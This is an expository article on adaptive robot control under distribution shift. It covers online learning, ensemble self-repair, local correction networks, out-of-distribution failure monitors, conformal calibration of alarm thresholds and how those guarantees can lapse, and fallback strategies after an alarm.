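A policy whose weights keep changing can, in principle, learn a response that it lacked. Lippi's simulated joint shows both the benefit and the risk. The joint follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05x_k + 0.15x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

where $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is random disturbance. The network trained on movements of about 0.3 radians, where the cubic term is at most about 0.004, much smaller than the disturbance. At 1 radian, the same term is 0.15. The network therefore had almost no chance to learn about it before the large movements began.

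In the learning version, the network adjusts its weights after every step, while a conventional controller keeps running beside it. The table gives the mean squared distance from the target path:

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With the frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With continued learning | 0.0044 |
| With learning that is too slow | 0.7096 |
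| With learning that is too fast | 19.3110 |

These averages cover only the 36 runs out of 100 in which the frozen network didn't diverge, so they make it look better than it was. The results for slow learning varied enormously, so a few bad runs probably account for most of its average. A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts a few parameters of a simple formula, had an error of 0.0062, so this task hardly needed a neural network.

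To see why fast learning fails, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{L}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. An update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the weight's error by $1 - \eta L$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta < 2/L$. With $L = 10$, a step size of 0.05 halves the error each time, while 0.3 doubles it and reverses its sign. In a control loop, the updates must also be slow compared with the joint's motion, or the network adapts to brief disturbances. Lippi limited the size of each update for this reason.

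The joint's position readings were exact. With a biased sensor, the method would presumably learn to follow a displaced path, since it reduces the measured error. Steady operation can also cause forgetting, because a joint that hardly moves provides little new information and a network that learns only from the latest step can forget how to act elsewhere.

### Learning from a consensus

Lippi's network always had a target path for comparison. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for an outside reference. Its controller is an ensemble of networks with memory, each reading a different random selection of the robot's sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it are unaffected.

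Each network outputs a mean action and a variance, and the ensemble combines these outputs using the Kalman gain. If one network outputs $+1$ with variance 0.01 and another outputs $-1$ with variance 0.09, the gain for the second is $0.01/(0.01+0.09) = 0.1$, so the combined action is $1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.8$. After every step, each network's weights change to make the combined action more likely, with larger changes for less certain networks.

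In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, adding 0.1 to the reading of one joint angle made every ensemble of networks lose the ability to walk. With learning switched on, ensembles whose networks each received readings from about 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered to near their original reward over 100 episodes, but an ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover. When a joint reading dropped to zero instead, the 50% ensemble partly recovered.

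The consensus may be wrong. If the two variances in the example were swapped, the network with the faulty sensor would dominate the combined action, which would be $-0.8$. Learning would then move the network with the working sensor towards this mistake, removing the disagreement that might have revealed the fault. A biased reading can make this more likely, because a network is unlikely to raise its variance when the value looks normal.

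In the experiment, the consensus was at first too poor for the robot to walk, yet learning from it led to recovery. The idea that accurate networks correct inaccurate ones doesn't fully explain this. Lemmel and colleagues tested single faults in simulation, with three random seeds per ensemble in the joint-angle test. They leave several simultaneous faults and real robots to future work.

### Adding a correction for each change

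Another approach keeps the original controller and adds separate networks to correct its actions. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, studied a simulated walker controlled from camera images. When the system recognises a known change, such as a heavier torso, a small network trained for that change, which Zhao calls a local expert, adds a correction to the original action. Each local expert learns from pairs of better and worse actions recorded under its change.

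| Change | Original return | Effect of the local expert |
|---|---|---|
| Torso 3 times as heavy | 26.4 | +5.3 |
| Torso 5 times as heavy | 26.8 | +6.0 |
| Gravity 5 times as strong | 21.3 | +2.6 |
| Weaker actuators | 65.2 | −17.1 |

The last two effects could be due to chance. The gains for heavier torsos are statistically clear and were slightly larger in a second set of runs, but they restored little of the lost performance. Under harmless changes to friction and damping, the same controller scored more than 930.

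Directly finetuning the original controller lowered its return under normal conditions by 20 in one set of runs and 50 in another. A single correction applied everywhere lowered that return by 410. The local experts caused no clear loss, because the system switched them off when conditions looked normal.

### Signs of an unfamiliar situation

Systems that switch in this way need a detector. One option is to train several networks from different starting weights and measure how much their actions differ. The networks tend to agree where they had training data and may disagree elsewhere. But agreement doesn't prove that an action is safe, because the networks will also agree on a meaningless action if they all revert to the same constant on unfamiliar images, as the work by Kang and colleagues suggests they might.

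Zhao's detector instead measures how far an observation's features $h$ lie from those of normal operation. For the walker, it uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the normal features and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal features vary little. At a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of normal observations, the detector caught more than 95% of observations for every heavier torso tested, including weights that it had not met during calibration.

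This may be easier than it sounds, because a walker with a return of 26 out of a possible 1,000 is hardly walking, and the detector may be responding to the failure rather than its cause. That would be useful for stopping a robot but too late to prevent a fall. A simpler rule, which picks the nearest known type of situation, classed 46% of observations as normal when the actuators were weak, although the controller was performing very badly.

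Other monitors track behaviour over time. Sentinel (2024) checks whether a policy that samples its actions keeps to a consistent plan from one moment to the next. A policy can fail while acting consistently, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the task is progressing. FAIL-Detect (2025) learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when its score is unusual for that stage of the task. SAFE (2025) learns from both successful and failed runs to estimate the risk of failure from a vision-language-action model's internal features.

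Many of these checks could miss a biased position sensor. A monitor with an independent camera is more likely to detect the error, because the camera can show that the drone is in the wrong place.

### Where to set the threshold

Every such monitor needs a score above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from earlier runs. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard rule: sort the scores of $K$ calibration runs and take the one in position

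$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 runs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

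If the calibration runs were all successful, the threshold limits false alarms to 10% of successful runs on average. It does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. The score should also summarise the whole run, for example by taking the highest value reached. Otherwise, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of individual observations would raise a false alarm in more than 99% of normal runs of 100 observations if the errors were independent.

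### Why the guarantee can lapse

The ranking argument fails if the new runs differ from the calibration runs, and in a control loop the threshold can cause that difference. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which guaranteed safety becomes certain failure.

A point at position $x$ must not go below zero. Its true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, but the controller's model gives it as $u$, which has the wrong sign. The calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and use the constant command $u = -0.3$ for 2 seconds. This moves the point upwards, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34.

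A new controller now uses 1.34 as its safety margin. To keep the point above zero despite an error of that size, it chooses

$$u = \max(-0.3,\; 1.34 - 0.5x)$$

For every start between 0 and 1, this command is positive. The model predicts it will push the point up, but it pushes the point down, and every run crosses zero. The calibration was correct for the old policy, but the new policy makes the model's error larger than 1.34 in every run.

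One remedy is to collect new data after each change of policy and add an allowance for how much the next change could increase the model's error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles, using a margin meant to cover the model's error in at least 90% of runs. The margin covered the error in 66.8% of runs when calibrated once, 87.2% when recalibrated without the allowance, and 99.8% with their method. The robot stayed safe in every run under all three approaches, so missing the coverage target doesn't always lead to an accident. The allowance can become very conservative on long tasks, because the theoretical bound behind it grows exponentially with time.

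Other agents can also shift the data. In simulations by Binny and Dixit, vehicles predict each other's movements and keep a conformal margin around the predictions. When one vehicle changes its margin, the others react, which changes the data it has to predict. With three vehicles that all used such margins, one-off calibration left the true position outside the predicted region 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only one of which used a margin, this happened 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%, so the margin was far too wide. The vehicle strayed about twice as far from its reference path as it did after repeated calibration, and sometimes the two vehicles blocked each other.

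Repeating the calibration and retraining the predictor each time reduced the misses to 7.1% with three vehicles and 4.1% with two. Success rose to 97.0% in both cases, from 88.5% with three vehicles and 90.5% with two. However, the process is only certain to settle if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next. Without retraining, the margins for three vehicles began to change again after seeming to settle.

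### After the alarm

Detecting a change isn't enough to determine the right correction. If a drone's monitor reports that its position is probably wrong by half a metre, that doesn't establish whether the drone should move left or right. Zhao's detector separated normal from changed conditions almost perfectly, but eight methods for telling familiar changes from new ones did little better than chance. Even for a known change, the distance didn't give the direction or size of the correction, so the local experts had to learn both from examples.

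Simpler alternatives to a learned correction are to ignore a suspect sensor, switch to a more cautious controller, stop, or call a person. Ignoring a sensor works when others supply the same information, as the joint sensors did for ANYmal. A person can help if there is time. Lemmel and colleagues describe a method that hands control to an expert when an ensemble's members disagree too much, but they note that people can't supply joint commands at the speed of a control loop. The policy should regain control only when disagreement falls below a lower threshold than the one that triggered the handover, or control may switch back and forth.

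Any fallback works only if the alarm comes early enough to carry it out. A drone flying at 5 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm, the drone travels another 1.5 metres before braking, so it needs 4 metres in total. If the observations become unfamiliar only 3 metres before a pillar, the drone will hit the pillar even though the monitor correctly detects the change.

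The fallback also needs reliable information. A cautious controller that uses the same biased position sensor will still fly the drone to the wrong place, even if it flies slowly and smoothly. Braking with a separate speed sensor avoids that problem, but the drone then has to hover or land without an accurate estimate of its position.
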